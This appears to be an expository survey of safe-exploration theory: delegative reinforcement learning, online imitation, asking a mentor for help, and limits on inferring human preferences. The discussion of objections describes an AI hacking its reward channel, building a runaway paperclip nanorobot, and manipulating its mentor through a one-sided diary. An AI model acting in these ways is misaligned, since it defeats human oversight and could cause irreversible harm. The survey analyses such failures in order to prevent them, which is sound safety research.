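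The reader replied that this was only part of the problem. If the AI is carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor and the mentor doesn't understand how reactors work, the mentor's actions won't be sane. The AI could write the plan in the diary first, but the reader considered this essentially the same as transparency, which would then be the main solution to the problem.

Kosoy accepted the comparison but thought the diary still had an advantage, because transparency wouldn't require a separate technique. The mentor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors, so an agent that has learned how the mentor behaves wouldn't either.

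The discussion was about delegative reinforcement learning, where the mentor has to avoid fatal actions but only sometimes has to take the best one. The objection is stronger against DIRL, because a strictly β-rational mentor's favourite action must be optimal at every history. A diary would make this assumption more plausible in the example of the keeper and the tank, but using one to make the assumption true is only an informal proposal. Kosoy said she would like to see a formal analysis, and neither the July theorem nor the November revision includes one.

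### Should the agent ever explore a corrupt state?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised related doubts after the Alignment Newsletter summarised delegative reinforcement learning in an issue titled *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*. He thought it very unlikely that an AI would cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and was more worried that one would do so on purpose. Kosoy answered that most intentional catastrophes can also be seen as the result of ignorance. For instance, an agent that hacks its own reward channel doesn't know which states are corrupt, and it can learn this from a mentor who avoids those states.

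Shah said that it doesn't feel like much progress if the guarantee works only because the agent never goes anywhere that reward hacking could occur. Kosoy confirmed that the method works by keeping the agent out of such places. In delegative reinforcement learning, the designer replaces the corrupt states in each hypothesis with an inescapable state that gives no reward, and otherwise runs the usual algorithm. She asked whether an agent should explore a state in which someone has scrambled the human's brain to make them give high rewards. Shah agreed that it shouldn't.

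This settles the extreme case, but real corruption is often a matter of degree, and a mentor won't avoid all of it. Kosoy acknowledged that her model was extremely simplified here and pointed to the November revision of DIRL as a version with continuous corruption.

Shah then described an AI that aims to make paperclips. It builds a complicated gadget, and the mentor doesn't realise it is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy replied that the mentor wouldn't build something weird and complicated that it didn't understand, so the AI wouldn't either. To keep this from being too restrictive, she again relied on the diary, where the AI would have to explain its plans in terms the mentor could follow and find convincing.

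The AI might use the diary to manipulate the mentor. Kosoy thought this was partly prevented because the AI could write only explanations that the mentor might have produced itself. But she admitted that this wasn't enough, because the AI could write down every argument the mentor would have thought of for a plan and leave out every argument against it. She hoped to strengthen the defence with ideas from AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

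Shah asked whether any of this was safer than having a human review all of the AI's actions, or whether it only reduced the work of reviewing. Kosoy said that the current version was more or less the latter, with a rather conservative reviewer. This claim is modest, but the reduction is important over a long run because DIRL's bound on the expected number of delegations grows only as t^(2/3), while a reviewer who checked everything would have to look at every round.

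Shah and Kosoy didn't resolve their disagreement about the list of hypotheses. Shah suspected that the main difficulty was having the right hypotheses. Kosoy argued that any AI powerful enough to matter must already have sophisticated models of people, so modelling the mentor as well shouldn't make the task substantially harder. Shah thought there would be many more hypotheses for capable behaviour than for safe, capable behaviour. Kosoy's argument gives a reason to expect an accurate model of the mentor to be somewhere on the list, but it doesn't show that the model will have a high prior probability. In her theorems, a low prior probability can mean that the agent needs a far longer horizon to do well.

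## Weaker mentors: showing the agent the reward, or only imitating (late 2017 to 2026)

The keeper who slightly overwaters the plants 60% of the time can't serve as DIRL's mentor, because the action they take most often isn't optimal. In October 2017, Kosoy published a variant that can accept this keeper, called delegative reinforcement learning (DRL). In DRL the agent sees the reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the mentor can be a much poorer guide to what is best.

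### What the mentor still has to do

Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action whose loss stays above zero as the horizon grows.
- It takes some nearly optimal action with a probability above ε.

In the October post, an action counts as nearly optimal if its loss shrinks faster than 1/t, so it wastes a vanishing fraction of one round. The 2019 paper requires an action that is exactly optimal at every sufficiently long horizon.

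Idling in the greenhouse has a loss of 1/t, so a sane keeper may idle as often as they like, provided they sometimes water. A keeper who idles 99% of the time and waters the other 1% is ε-sane for ε = 0.005. The overwatering keeper also qualifies, as long as too much water loses a few rounds and never kills the plants.

DRL is stricter about the mentor than DIRL in one respect. DIRL's β-rational mentor may take a fatal action with a tiny probability, but for DRL's sane mentor that probability must be exactly zero. A Boltzmann mentor gives every action some probability, so it can't be sane in a world with traps, however large its β. A person who presses a fatal button by mistake once in ten million tries isn't sane in this sense either.

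The environment must also be an MDP with finitely many states. Kosoy expects the result to extend to a much larger class of environments, though not to all. The hypotheses may disagree about how the world changes and how the mentor acts, but they all share one reward function. This makes the reward visible to the agent, which can always calculate it from what it has observed.

### Learning from a keeper who mostly idles

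In the earlier example, one of the three actions A, B and C is useful, one is idle and one is fatal. Suppose the mentor takes the useful action slightly more than 10% of the time and otherwise idles. The agent starts with six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the roles, and picks one at random, say one in which A is useful. It can't safely take A, because A is fatal under two of the other hypotheses, so it delegates.

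The mentor takes B, and the round earns 0. B can't be fatal, because a sane mentor never takes a fatal action, and it can't be useful, because it earned nothing. The agent still has to find out which of A and C is useful and which is fatal. It delegates until the mentor takes the useful action, which takes fewer than ten delegations on average, and then takes that action itself. Over a long horizon the agent's value approaches 1, although the mentor's is only about 0.1.

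The DIRL agent in the earlier example needed 36,000 delegations to tell the useful action from the idle one. An agent that sees the reward can tell them apart after one round of each.

The algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper does this for any finite list of hypotheses. It divides the run into intervals of about t^(1/4) rounds. At the start of each interval, the agent samples one hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, the agent delegates if at least one hypothesis it still holds implies that the mentor would never take that action in the current state. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold of about t^(-1/4).

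Without the safety check, this would be Thompson sampling, which works well where there are no traps. The check keeps the agent out of traps, because any action a sane mentor might take is safe. In a fixed finite MDP, a safe mistake sets the agent back by at most a fixed number of rounds, however long the horizon. The regret over the whole run is therefore close to the sum of the regrets in the intervals, and the standard analysis of Thompson sampling applies to each interval.

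Write m for the length of an interval, η for the belief threshold, N for the number of hypotheses, |A| for the number of actions and c for the average cost in rounds of a safe mistake. Up to a constant factor, the average shortfall is then at most

Nη + c/m + √(m ln N / (tη)) + (m ln N / (tη²)) × (1/ε + |A|).

The first term covers runs in which the agent discards the true hypothesis, and c/m covers the loss from changing plans between intervals. The square root covers the time the agent spends on wrong plans while it learns. The last term covers intervals that a delegation interrupts. With m = t^(1/4) and η = t^(-1/4), all four terms are of order t^(-1/4), so the regret is of order t^(3/4) rounds.

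In the usual notation for n rounds, DRL's upper limit on regret is of order n^(3/4), compared with n^(2/3) for DIRL with a sufficiently rational mentor. Its limit on delegations is of order t^(1/4), compared with t^(2/3) for DIRL. At t = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors, DRL's limits are about 31,600 rounds of regret and 32 delegations, while DIRL's are 10,000 of each. DRL's regret limit is higher because the agent has to find the best action by trial, and its delegation limit is lower because it needs the mentor only to learn what is safe. The limits come from two different proofs, so they don't establish that a DRL agent would do worse.

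A policy that always delegates wouldn't achieve this. Kosoy's example is a bandit problem, where every action is safe because none has lasting effects. Even a mentor who chooses at random is then sane for a small enough ε, but copying that mentor forever loses a constant share of the attainable reward unless all the actions are equally good.

### Objections and corrupt states

A reader of the October post suspected that the result covers only ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The reader pointed to a step in the proof that discards all states the agent can't reach from the starting state. But this step doesn't discard traps. A poisoned greenhouse stays in the model because the agent can reach it from a healthy one, even though it can't get back.

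The October post also allows corrupt states, in which neither the mentor nor the reward signal is reliable. In an uncorrupted state, the mentor must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt one, and at least one almost optimal action must be certain to avoid corrupt states. Hypotheses may assign different rewards in corrupt states, but if the current state is uncorrupted under two hypotheses, both must assign the same reward there.

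Kosoy concedes that this is still unrealistic for human mentors. It assumes the mentor can already avoid every catastrophe, so the model can't describe an AI meant to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent themselves. *New paper* (2019), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, mentions a further variant, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*. This variant relaxes the assumptions so that the agent can mitigate catastrophes the mentor couldn't handle alone.

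### Two safe actions

A sane mentor would not be good enough if the reward were hidden, as in DIRL. A made-up example, not one of Kosoy's, shows this. Suppose the greenhouse has blinds that the agent can open or close in each round. Under the first hypothesis, the keeper wants sun on the plants, so open blinds earn 1 and closed blinds earn 0. Under the second, the keeper wants shade, and the rewards are reversed. Neither choice does lasting harm, and the camera picture is the same under both hypotheses.

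Suppose the keeper opens the blinds half the time and closes them the other half, whichever hypothesis is true. This keeper is sane for every ε below one half. But each time the agent delegates, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by 0.5/0.5, which is 1, whether the keeper opens or closes the blinds. The agent therefore stays as uncertain as it was at the start, however many times it delegates.

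As with the two buttons, any policy gets at most one half under one of the hypotheses, so the pair isn't learnable. If the agent could see the reward, it would learn in one round which way the blinds should go.

A β-rational keeper couldn't behave like this. If sun is better, closing the blinds has a loss of 1/t, so the keeper can close them at most exp(-β/t) times as often as the keeper opens them. Even if the keeper made the right choice only 51% of the time, the agent could become 99% sure which choice was right after about 5,600 delegations on average.

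The mentor in DRL can be careless about everyday choices only because the agent learns from the reward signal what those choices are worth. Without that signal, the agent can still learn from a sane mentor which actions are safe, but not always what to aim for.

### Copying the mentor without a goal

An agent that can't learn what to aim for can still try to behave as the mentor would. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a guarantee for an agent that does this in a single run with no resets. Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, which Cohen and colleagues compare to giving a driving agent a new car after every crash.

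Their agent observes what happens and, when it delegates, which action the mentor takes. The setup has no reward. The environment can be anything, because the agent doesn't have to predict it. The mentor can also behave in any way, even irrationally or randomly, and its actions can depend on the whole history. The only requirement is that the agent's countable list of models includes an exact model of the mentor, with prior probability w.

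In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the models by current probability and keeps a top set. A model belongs to the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of all models at least as likely as it, itself included. The designer chooses α, which should be a few orders of magnitude smaller than w.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to the mentor taking that action.
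3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and it delegates with the probability left over.

Suppose two models of the keeper are in the top set. In one, the keeper waters 73% of the time and idles 27%. In the other, the keeper waters 60% of the time and idles 40%. The agent then waters 60% of the time, idles 27%, and delegates the remaining 13%. If the probability of using weedkiller is zero in either model, the agent never uses it on its own.

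A DIRL agent delegates when its hypotheses disagree about which action is good, while the imitator delegates when its models disagree about how often the mentor would take an action. Once both have learned all they can from the keeper who waters 73% of the time, the DIRL agent waters in practically every round, but the imitator still idles 27% of the time. It copies the mentor's mistakes and can't do better than the mentor.

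In return, imitation requires no assumption about the mentor's rationality. If the keeper systematically overwaters, DIRL's theorem no longer applies, but the imitator still copies the keeper, overwatering included.

### How strong the imitation guarantee is

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, choosing at random in proportions that suit each client. The imitator has about half a million models of the travel agent. A client quits if the recommendations make some other set of tastes more than 100 times as likely as the client's own. In 20 runs of 32,768 rounds, the imitator delegated an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients ask for a recommendation in three-eighths of the rounds, so the imitator delegated roughly 4% of the requests.

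The theorems are much weaker than this result suggests. Let θ be the probability of delegating in a given round. The expected sum of θ³ over the whole infinite run is at most

|A| × α^(-3) × (24/w + 12).

Because the formula cubes each probability, the agent may keep delegating forever, but less and less often. For example, if θ fell as one over the square root of the number of rounds, the sum would be finite but the number of delegations would grow without limit. The formula still implies that the expected number of delegations in the first t rounds grows no faster than t^(2/3), which has the same exponent as DIRL's bound.

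With three actions, w = 1% and α = 0.0001, the right-hand side is about 7 × 10^15, so the limit on delegations is useless until t exceeds that number. At these values, the true model stays in the top set for the entire run with a probability of at least 99%. A smaller α would make this more certain, but it would also steeply raise the limit on delegations. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved.

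Their safety result concerns bad events, such as poisoning the greenhouse. If the true model stays in the top set, and neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to who chose an action, then the imitator's probability of causing an event goes to zero as the mentor's does. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post on the result, points out that the limit is taken over less and less likely events, not over time.

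This guarantee is also informative only at extreme values. For 1,000 rounds and the numbers above, its formula limits the imitator's risk only if the mentor's risk is below about 10^-8,400,000. A simple calculation gives a tighter bound over short runs. While the true model is in the top set, the agent's own chance of taking an action is at most the mentor's, and delegating can at most double it. So any given sequence of 1,000 rounds is at most 2^1000 (about 10^301) times as likely as it would be under the mentor. If the mentor would never cause an event, the imitator's probability of causing it is also zero as long as the true model stays in the top set.

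Cohen and colleagues think it is infeasible in many settings to assume that the list contains an exact model of the mentor. They suggest that if the closest model on the list rarely causes a particular disaster, the imitator might rarely cause it either, but they haven't proved this.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced probabilities over a list of hypotheses with a measure of how similar two situations are. In each of T rounds, their agent sees an input, then either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these chances across all rounds. The agent never observes the chances, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. When it asks, it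 sees the mentor's action for the current input, and that action takes effect.

The mentor follows a fixed rule with no randomness. The rule needn't be optimal, because the agent's regret is measured against the mentor. The agent must be able to apply what it learns from one input to similar ones, an assumption called local generalization. If the agent faces input x but takes the mentor's action for x′ instead of its action for x, the chance of survival changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

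This assumption isn't enough. Suppose the input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Which action is safe varies with no pattern across sections. The mentor always survives because it knows which action is safe in each section.

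If the agent asks 1,000 times in a million rounds, it learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, each carrying an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000. Plaut and colleagues generalise this construction to prove that if an algorithm's share of rounds spent asking goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value.

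The way out is to restrict the set of rules that the mentor might follow. The agent knows this set, and the set must be simple enough for ordinary online learning to succeed on it. (The exact requirement is a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many patterns of choices the rules in a set can produce.)

The algorithm uses a standard learning method called Hedge, which gives each candidate rule a weight, lowers the weights of rules that contradict the mentor, and proposes an action. The agent then finds the most similar earlier input on which it asked for help and saw the mentor take that action. If that input is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor for help. It also asks at random times to update the weights.

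Suppose the input is the soil's moisture, and the keeper waters below some level the agent doesn't know. The agent has seen the keeper water at 0.30, and its distance limit is 0.02. At 0.31, Hedge proposes watering, and the agent waters. At 0.45, Hedge might propose the same, but the agent asks, because it has never seen the keeper water soil that moist. If the keeper's level is 0.305, watering at 0.31 was a mistake, but it raised the risk by at most 0.01 × L.

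Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance limit keeps the risk added by each one small. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with a single measurement and T = 1,000,000, the agent makes on the order of 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most about 0.0001 × L, so the total is at most about 0.01 × L. As T grows, the total added risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor both go to zero. In the version presented at the ICML conference in 2025, the regret is the difference between the logarithms of the two survival chances instead of between the chances themselves.

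### From survival to reward

An agent can survive indefinitely without doing anything useful. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore ended by posing the open problem of whether an agent with one attempt in an MDP with irreversible mistakes can earn a high reward while asking for help less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) showed that this is possible if the agent can judge similarity. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2026.

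There may now be infinitely many states, and each action affects which state comes next. The agent still doesn't observe the reward. Its regret is what the mentor would have earned over T rounds from the same start, minus what the agent earns. Unlike the episodic guarantees, this regret includes everything the agent loses by poisoning the greenhouse.

The proof splits the regret into two parts. The first compares the states the agent reaches with those the mentor would have reached, and the second compares their actions in the agent's states. In the first part, local generalization means that an action learned in a similar state changes the probabilities for the next state only slightly. The proof treats each such change as a small chance of catastrophe. The algorithm keeps the sum of these chances close to zero, and the agent can lose at most T rounds of reward by reaching a worse state.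 This part of the regret is therefore at most T times a quantity that goes to zero, so it grows more slowly than T.

With n measurements per state, the regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constants and logarithms. For T = 1,000,000, this gives the following figures.

| Measurements per state | Exponent | Order of the number of questions | Share of all rounds |
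|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 3 | 7/8 | 178,000 | 18% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 | 93% |

The agent has to cover the space of possible states with examples, and the number it needs rises rapidly with the number of measurements. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It asks too often and needs a perfect measure of distance between states. If a bottle of plant food and a bottle of weedkiller look nearly the same to the camera, an agent that measures distance by the picture may treat them as the same situation and pour the weedkiller without asking.

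This agent's actions don't depend on the reward, so a single run comes close to the mentor's total under every possible reward function. If the keeper with the blinds followed a fixed rule that opened them half the time, the agent would earn about one half whether the plants needed sun or shade. It would match the keeper without learning what the keeper wanted, and nothing in the algorithm would help it do better.

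Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that Kosoy's 2019 agent can do better than a mediocre mentor. They also write that its regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the bound depends instead on the number of hypotheses, N, and grows slightly faster than N^(3/2). They describe their result as the first guarantee of its kind for MDPs with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states, and compare it with the 2019 paper but not with DIRL. DIRL's theorem also covers a hidden reward and already allowed infinitely many states. It needs a far more rational mentor and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, but its benchmark is the best attainable value rather than the mentor's.

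## When the mentor's rationality is unknown (2017 to 2026)

A DIRL agent can infer that the keeper wants sun on the plants only because it assumes that the keeper tends to act on that wish. Kosoy builds in this assumption by requiring that under every hypothesis, true or false, the mentor is β-rational for that hypothesis's reward. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018, first posted as a preprint in late 2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without some assumption of this kind, one can infer nothing about the goal from behaviour.

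### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

Suppose the keeper always opens the blinds. A rational planner with a reward for sun would produce this behaviour. So would an anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action for its reward, with a reward for shade. An indifferent planner, which ignores its reward and always opens the blinds, would produce it with any reward. An indifferent planner can be built for any policy, which proves their first theorem, that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

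More data doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the person's whole policy. Watching the person in other environments doesn't necessarily help either, because an anti-rational planner with the opposite reward acts like a rational one in every environment. The ambiguity is therefore worse than what remains when the observer knows how rational the person is.

A DIRL agent has to identify which of the mentor's actions are mistakes, because it is supposed to outperform a mentor who may idle nearly half the time. An agent that only copies the mentor can ignore this problem.

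An agent that guesses wrong can lose a lot. As before with the blinds, any policy loses at least half the attainable reward under one of the two wishes. The general proof is similar:

1. Take the reward R with the largest gap between the best and worst policies. This gap is the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward.
2. For any policy, the regret under R and the regret under the opposite reward, -R, add up to this gap. One of them is therefore at least half the gap.
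3. Both rewards fit the person's behaviour, so no observation can rule out the worse case.

An observer who considers only a few planners can do better. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which simulated people with different tastes walk through a grid of restaurants. The learner considered six noisy planners. In some, a nearby doughnut shop could divert the person from a long-term plan, and in some, the person didn't know which restaurants were open. The learner inferred the tastes fairly well, but the designers had excluded the reversed reading in advance by including no anti-rational planner. Even then, some of the learner's conclusions had the form "either this person's choices are very noisy or this person is inconsistent over time".

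### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. In the NeurIPS 2018 version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong asked whether preferring the simplest explanation would also identify the right planner and reward. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object.

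Any planner and reward that explain a policy also contain that policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. The shortest explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the policy itself. But three absurd explanations are only slightly longer than the policy:

- The person wants nothing and simply follows the policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action that follows the policy, and greedily collects it.
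- The person gets a reward of -1 for each such action, and greedily picks the action with the lowest reward.

A sensible explanation probably needs many more bits, because it has to specify the size of each of the person's biases. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such differences. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation 100 bits longer starts out about 10^30 times less likely.

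The reversed reading is a separate problem. A program that specifies a sensible planner and reward needs a few extra instructions to negate both, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

These arguments vary in strength. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that sensible explanations are complex. They base this on psychology and on the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple way to infer someone's goals. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a one-character program. The two therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has made fully precise.

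"About as simple" still allows some difference in length, and a difference of twenty bits would change the odds by a factor of about a million. But negating both the planner and the reward twice gives back the original pair, so the argument doesn't establish which pair is shorter. A planner that looks for the maximum needs nearly the same code as one that looks for the minimum.

People judge each other's goals and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions because no amount of observation can establish them.

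### The reversed keeper in DIRL

β-rationality is a normative assumption in this sense. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the keeper wants sun or shade, or whether the keeper tends to pick the better or the worse action. The better choice earns 1 for the round and the worse choice earns 0, and neither has lasting effects. We set t to 1,000,000 and β to t, so a Boltzmann-rational keeper makes the better choice 73% of the time. The anti-rational keeper makes it only 27% of the time.

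| Keeper wants | Keeper tends to pick | Chance of opening the blinds | Before | After one opening | After many rounds, 73% of them openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | The better action | 73% | 25% | 36.5% | 50% |
| Shade | The better action | 27% | 25% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Sun | The worse action | 27% | 25% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Shade | The worse action | 73% | 25% | 36.5% | 50% |

Each action is as likely under the first hypothesis as under the last, so the odds between them never change. Lemma A's agent would delegate forever, because it acts alone only when an action's expected loss is below a hundredth of a round, and here every action has an expected loss of half a round. If the keeper wants sun and is rational, the agent earns about 73% of the attainable reward, no more than the keeper would have earned alone.

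DIRL excludes the last two hypotheses because a β-rational mentor's most likely action must have a loss of 0, and under these hypotheses the keeper's most likely action wastes a round. With the first two left, the agent needs only a few delegations to learn what the keeper wants.

The designer could instead keep the reversed reading and give it a low prior. The keeper's behaviour doesn't count against the reversed reading at all, so if it starts out a thousand times less likely than the straightforward one, it stays that way. The agent would then act sensibly, but only because of the designer's prior.

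### Kosoy's reply

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, arguing that we can ascribe a goal to a policy from its behaviour alone if the policy pursues the goal well enough. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how short a complete explanation of the behaviour is, whereas Kosoy asks how hard it would be to pursue the goal equally well.

Fix a prior over environments, and let U be a candidate utility function, which assigns a total value to every possible course of events. To score U for a policy π, find the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well as π by U, then subtract the length of the shortest program for U. With K for program length, the measure is

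g₀(π) = the highest value, over all U, of [the lowest K(π′) among policies π′ that do at least as well as π by U] - K(U).

The natural candidates for the policy's goal are the utility functions that reach the highest score or come close to it. A goal scores well if it is short to state but hard to pursue as successfully as π does. The absurd explanations then do badly:

| Goal ascribed to the keeper | Length of the goal | Shortest policy that does as well | Score |
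|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy plants | Short | Long, if the keeper is skilful | High |
| Dead plants | Short | Very short | About 0 or below |
| Doing exactly what the keeper does | About as long as the keeper's policy | No longer than the keeper's policy | About 0 or below |
| Nothing | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | About 0 |

If healthy plants get a high score, every short policy must be worse than the keeper at growing plants. Those policies are then all better than the keeper at the opposite goal, dead plants, so that goal can't also get a high score. The measure therefore distinguishes a reward from its negative, which the simplicity prior did not.

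A fuller version of the measure, which Kosoy calls ADAM (algorithmic descriptive agency measure), infers the agent's prior as well as its goal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests reading the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. A computable policy scores at most about the length of its description. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, maximises expected utility under a prior over all computable environments. It is not computable, and its score is infinite.

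### Objections and open problems

A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that a very capable agent may get a low score. A program that searches possible plans for the one that best achieves U is as long as U, plus a fixed amount for the search procedure and a few bits to set the number of search steps. Those few bits can specify far more steps than any real computer could run. Such a program would probably pursue U extremely well, but its score would be small because it is barely longer than U.

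The same argument seems to apply to people. If a short search program with unlimited time could outdo the keeper at growing plants, then "healthy plants" doesn't get a high score for the keeper either. Kosoy agreed the point was important and said she expected the version based on program length alone to be only a toy model. A realistic version would also penalize computation. She has sketched one that combines program length and memory use with the logarithm of running time, so that a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to the total as writing out those n bits.

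There is also no proof that the measure would single out one goal. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI's policy is the same for two computable utility functions, then close to any possible course of events, one function is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. Another reader asked whether the functions could differ in places the policy never visits. Kosoy replied that this makes the conjecture "obviously false" as stated. For example, the second function could match the first everywhere except after one action that the policy never takes, where it is always 0. She suggested repairs, but a corrected version remains a conjecture.

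Even a corrected version would cover only agents with an infinite score. Such agents are already optimal, so a helper that knew their goals couldn't improve on them. For agents with a finite score, Kosoy notes that errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the gains from better optimisation. One of her proposals is to give the helper faster hardware than the original agent had.

This measure also couldn't simply replace β-rationality in DIRL. It takes a complete policy as input, including what the keeper would do in situations that never arise, while a DIRL agent observes only the mentor's choices in one run. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general.

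In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a computable measure of how far a system's behaviour is directed at a known utility function or a set of candidate utility functions. They adapted maximum causal entropy, a standard IRL model, and provided algorithms for MDPs and causal models.

### Mentors who are almost as described

Anti-rational mentors are mainly of theoretical interest. In practice, a designer is more likely to have a roughly correct model of the mentor that is wrong in some details. For learners with unlimited data, Skalse and Abate (2023) give a general rule for which errors are harmless. Apart from some edge cases, an error is harmless exactly when the real mentor acts as the model predicts for some other reward that would be as good to optimise as the true one.

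A Boltzmann keeper with β = 200 acts exactly like one with β = 100 who values everything twice as much. Doubling a reward doesn't change which policy is better, so a learner that assumes the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly. But an anti-rational keeper acts like a rational one with the opposite reward, which is the worst possible reward to optimise.

The rule treats an inferred reward as either equivalent to the true one or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large the errors can be. The sum of squared differences between two rewards is an obvious but misleading measure. It is large for a reward and a thousand times that reward, which rank all policies the same way, and small for a tiny reward and its negative, which rank them in opposite ways.

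Their distance first removes these irrelevant differences. For each of the two rewards, it selects the smallest reward that differs only in ways that don't affect the comparison of policies, and rescales it to length 1. The distance is half the length of the difference between the two results. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites.

By this standard, they found that IRL is "highly sensitive" to errors in the model: very mild errors can lead to very large mistakes about the reward. This can happen when a mentor only slightly prefers the better action. With t = 1,000,000 and β = t^(3/4), a β-rational keeper who wants sun may open the blinds only 50.8% of the time. If some unmodelled habit shifts 0.8 of a percentage point from opening to closing, closing becomes slightly more common. A learner with unlimited data would then conclude that the keeper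 wants shade, and the distance between the inferred and true rewards would be 1.

In 2022, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan gave a partly more hopeful answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They showed that small biases chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under certain conditions this error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human.

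Skalse and Abate criticised these conditions. The analysis assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL. Many of its results also need strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the fit worsens quickly in every direction away from the best reward. Hong and colleagues left open how often this holds. They also measured error by the ordinary distance between rewards, so a slight preference for sun and a slight preference for shade would count as nearly the same.

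The learner can also be wrong about what the demonstrator was able to do. If the tap was locked, a keeper who idled may still have wanted to water. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work which found that such errors are sometimes catastrophic. DIRL rules them out by having the mentor choose from the same actions as the agent, but a real keeper might be unaware of some of those actions or unable to carry them out.

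### Demonstrators who are still learning

Most models of human choice assume that a person's policy stays the same, although people often get better at a task while demonstrating it. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) compared simulated demonstrators who were still learning and Boltzmann-rational ones who weren't.

In their simplest example, one action usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana. If the outcome is entirely random, a demonstrator who knows this has no reason to prefer either action and reveals nothing about their tastes. A demonstrator who is still learning might get an apple and then repeat the action or switch, which shows whether they liked it.

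Giles and Chan confirmed this in an environment with four states and three actions, using four rewards that all lead to the same Boltzmann policy. They ran 10 experiments with 500 demonstrations each. Watching the Boltzmann demonstrator gave the observer no information about which reward was true. With β = 5, watching a learner made the observer practically certain of the true reward.

They then ran 150 experiments on a 5 × 5 grid with one hole, two reward squares and 25 possible rewards. The learning demonstrator could be more informative than the Boltzmann one when β = 2, but the Boltzmann demonstrator was more informative when β = 10.

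Using the wrong model removed almost all the benefit. When the observer treated a learner as a fixed Boltzmann demonstrator, or a fixed Boltzmann demonstrator as a learner, it gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4% after 181 demonstrations. The errors were worst for the earliest demonstrations, which Giles and Chan see as a reason to let people practise before collecting data from them. In most cases, an observer that knew the demonstrator was learning did well even if it got some details of the learning process wrong. All the demonstrators were simulated, so these figures don't measure the size of the effect in real people.

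A DIRL hypothesis can describe a learning mentor, because the mentor's choices may depend on the whole history. But these learners begin by choosing at random, which strict β-rationality forbids wherever one action is better than another. In a greenhouse with weedkiller, a mentor choosing at random could also poison the plants within the first few rounds.

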